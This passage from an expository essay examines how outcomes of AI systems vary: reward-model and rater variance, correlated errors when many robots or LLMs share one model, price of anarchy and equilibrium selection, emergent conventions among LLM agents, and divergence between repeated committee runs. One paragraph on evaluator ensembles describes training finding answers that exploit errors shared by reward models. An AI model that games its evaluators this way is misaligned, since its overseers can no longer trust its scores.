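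Researchers would also need to separate the effect of new raters from the effect of retraining. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that when ten reward models were trained on the same data, their scores for the same response had variances of 3 to 14. These variances are hard to translate into welfare, because two models whose scores always differ by the same amount still prefer the same answers.

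Raters are inconsistent too. In the PRISM data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the median rater gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts she rated. So a system might learn something different from the same raters on another day.

A ranking can also change without much effect on welfare. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two comparisons, or 0.003% of the data, from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard changes the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. This resembles the evenly divided town, where a few votes decide the winner but both options are about equally good.

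### Robots built on one model

Now suppose there are M towns like the one above, each with its own robot, and the robots don't affect one another. Let σ² be the variance of welfare in each town and ρ the correlation between any two towns. The sum over all the towns has M variances of σ² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by M² gives the variance of their average:

(σ²/M)(1 + (M − 1)ρ).

The table shows the result for ten towns whose robots each copied one teacher, so that σ² is 0.0096.

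| Correlation ρ | Variance of the average | Share of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00096 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.00528 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.0096 | 100% |

When the robots learn independently, good and bad draws of teacher in different towns tend to offset each other. If all ten run on one model that copied one teacher, every town gets the same draw. Expected welfare is 0.52 in both cases, but the chance that all ten robots do B is 40% with a shared model and about one in 10,000 with separate ones. Adding more robots can't reduce the variance below ρσ². If seven towns share a model and three have their own, the average correlation is 0.47 and the variance is 52% of σ².

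A shared model can also concentrate harm on the same people. Suppose ten employers each use a robot that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. On average, a good applicant who applies to all ten gets one wrong rejection, whether or not the robots share a model. But almost no good applicant is rejected by all ten if the robots make independent mistakes, while one in ten gets no offer if they make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites Peng and Garg's finding that, in matching markets, a shared model can help applicants identify viable matches but disproportionately increases the variance of outcomes for high-risk people.

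Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known answers. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. At those correlations, averaging the three forecasts reduces the error variance by only 12% to 17%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. The paper suggests that overlapping training data, similar human feedback and similar architectures may explain the correlations.

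Part of the correlation between the models' errors would exist between any good forecasters. Two models that both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads make identical errors, whichever way it lands. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related point that two models may agree more than expected because some questions are easy and others hard. This matters for deciding whether the companies' models are too alike, but averaging still can't cancel an error that all the models make.

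Averaging several reward models has the same limitation. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging cancels the errors on which the models disagree but keeps those they share, and training can find answers that exploit the shared errors. The paper also cites a result that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. For example, suppose three robots each fail half the time and the failures of any two are uncorrelated. If all three are independent, they all fail together an eighth of the time. If the third fails exactly when the other two both fail or both succeed, they all fail together a quarter of the time. If it fails exactly when only one of the others does, they never all fail together.

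### Which equilibrium the robots reach

When robots affect one another, the formula for averages no longer fully describes how widely outcomes can vary. In an earlier example, even small mistakes by two capable robots could destroy almost all the welfare. Robots that make no mistakes can still produce different outcomes if the game has several equilibria.

Suppose two robots each choose A or B. Each human gets 4 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B and nothing if they choose differently. Once both robots choose B, neither can help its human by switching alone. If both choose A with probability q and both choose B otherwise, average welfare is 2 + 2q and its variance is 4q(1 − q). The variance is 1 when q is 1/2, and close to zero when the robots almost always reach the same equilibrium, even if that equilibrium is B.

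The usual measure of the damage is the price of anarchy, which is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium. *Computer Science and Game Theory* credits the idea to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou in 1999. In this game it is 4/2 = 2, counting only equilibria in which the robots don't randomise. Another equilibrium, in which each robot chooses A with probability 1/3, is worth only 4/3 to each human. Including it raises the price of anarchy to 3.

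The price of anarchy is a guarantee for any equilibrium the robots might reach, and it can cover a whole class of games. For traffic, Roughgarden and Tardos showed that it is at most 4/3 if travel time on each road rises linearly with the number of cars, but unbounded if travel time can rise in other ways. It does not depend on how likely the worst equilibrium is. In the game above, it is the same whether the robots choose B once in a thousand games or every time. It also does not measure spread. In the earlier game with two cars and two routes, the price of anarchy is 4/3 even though the cars have only one equilibrium, so differences between equilibria add no variance.

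Calculating the probability of each outcome requires an assumption about how the robots learn. In *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) studied robots that gradually choose an action more often if it does better than their current average. Each equilibrium has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the robots end up there. If every pair of starting probabilities is equally likely, robots in the game above reach A 73.64% of the time and B 26.36% of the time. They almost never reach the equilibrium in which both randomise. Average welfare is therefore 3.47, with a variance of 0.78. The ratio of the best welfare to this average, which Panageas and Piliouras call the average price of anarchy, is about 1.15.

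How often the robots reach A depends on the assumed starting points. If both robots run on one model and always start with the same probability of choosing A, they reach A whenever that probability is above 1/3. If all such starting points are equally likely, they reach A 66.67% of the time instead of 73.64%.

Ratios also depend on where zero is set. Subtracting 1.9 from every payoff leaves A and B worth 2.1 and 0.1, which raises the price of anarchy between them from 2 to 21, even though the robots learn in the same way and the variance is still 0.78. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) uses a similar change in costs to show that even the average price of anarchy can grow without limit while the basins stay the same.

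Real robots may favour one equilibrium for reasons that are hard to predict. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired up 24 language-model agents and asked each to choose a letter. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Every group settled on a single letter. The letter varied between runs, but over as many as 40 runs per model, the groups settled on some letters far more often than others.

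Tests of single agents didn't predict which letter a group would adopt. When the choice was between Q and M, Llama-3.1-70B agents initially chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. By their third interaction the figure was 56.3%, and groups tended to adopt M. All letters earned the same reward in this experiment, so the bias did no harm, but a similar bias towards a worse option would reduce welfare. The share of stubborn agents needed to overturn a convention also varied, from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

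### Repeated runs of the same system

Even with the same teachers, models and instructions, two runs may end differently. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested committees of five language-model agents. Each committee debated a policy question with three options for 20 rounds, and the researchers repeated each condition about 20 times. They recorded the committee's average preference over the options, pᵣ(t), in run r after round t. The average distance between pairs of runs is

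D(t) = (2/(R(R − 1))) Σ ‖pᵣ(t) − pₛ(t)‖,

where the sum covers every pair of runs r and s. The slope of log D(t) between rounds 3 and 20 shows how fast the runs move apart. The table gives the results for one of the 12 scenarios, with the randomness setting, called temperature, at 0.

| Committee | Slope | Growth in distance from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
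| One model, assigned roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Several models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
| Several models, assigned roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

Using different models can make an average more reliable if the models work separately, but here the mixed committee without roles was the least stable. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing models, because most members of the mixed committees ran on models that the other committees didn't use. The slopes measure only how fast the runs diverged, not how far apart they finished or whether any recommendation was worse than another.

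Some of this instability comes from the companies' servers, which can give different answers even at temperature 0. To remove this source, Shimao and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on their own hardware, where exact repeats gave identical results. They reworded or reformatted each scenario in 19 ways that kept its meaning. The runs still diverged, and the committee often changed its recommendation. Agents that judged once without debating were often more stable, so the debate seems to amplify small differences. Letting agents see only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15 slowed the divergence in all four scenarios tested.

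This kind of instability may also occur without debate. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) studies how small changes alter a committee's transcript, but it doesn't claim that such branching is unique to committees. Not every branch changes the final decision.

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) incidentally measured how much a medical system's results vary between runs. The researchers ran a team of agents on 624 patients with rare diseases, then removed one agent at a time. The removed agents worked after the diagnosis, so removing them couldn't affect it. But the share of patients whose correct disease was ranked first still changed by as much as 2.4 percentage points, because the diagnosing agent ran again at a temperature of 0.3. In one comparison, 57 patients (9%) switched between a correct and an incorrect first diagnosis. Gains for some patients largely offset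 losses for others, so most of these changes didn't show in the average.

A single run can also make agents look more different than they are. In a traffic simulation with language models as drivers, some cars seemed to have their own driving styles. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) found that variation from one decision to the next was 1.0 to 4.8 times as large as the differences between cars, and that those differences weren't stable from run to run. Someone who saw only one run might credit a passenger's good journey to a better robot when the cause was luck.

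A single run gives no estimate of how much outcomes vary, but *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports that researchers have often relied on single runs. The study instead used 30 runs of a simulated online forum, each with a different random seed. If results are roughly normally distributed, 30 runs give a 99% confidence interval for the mean that extends half a standard deviation to each side.
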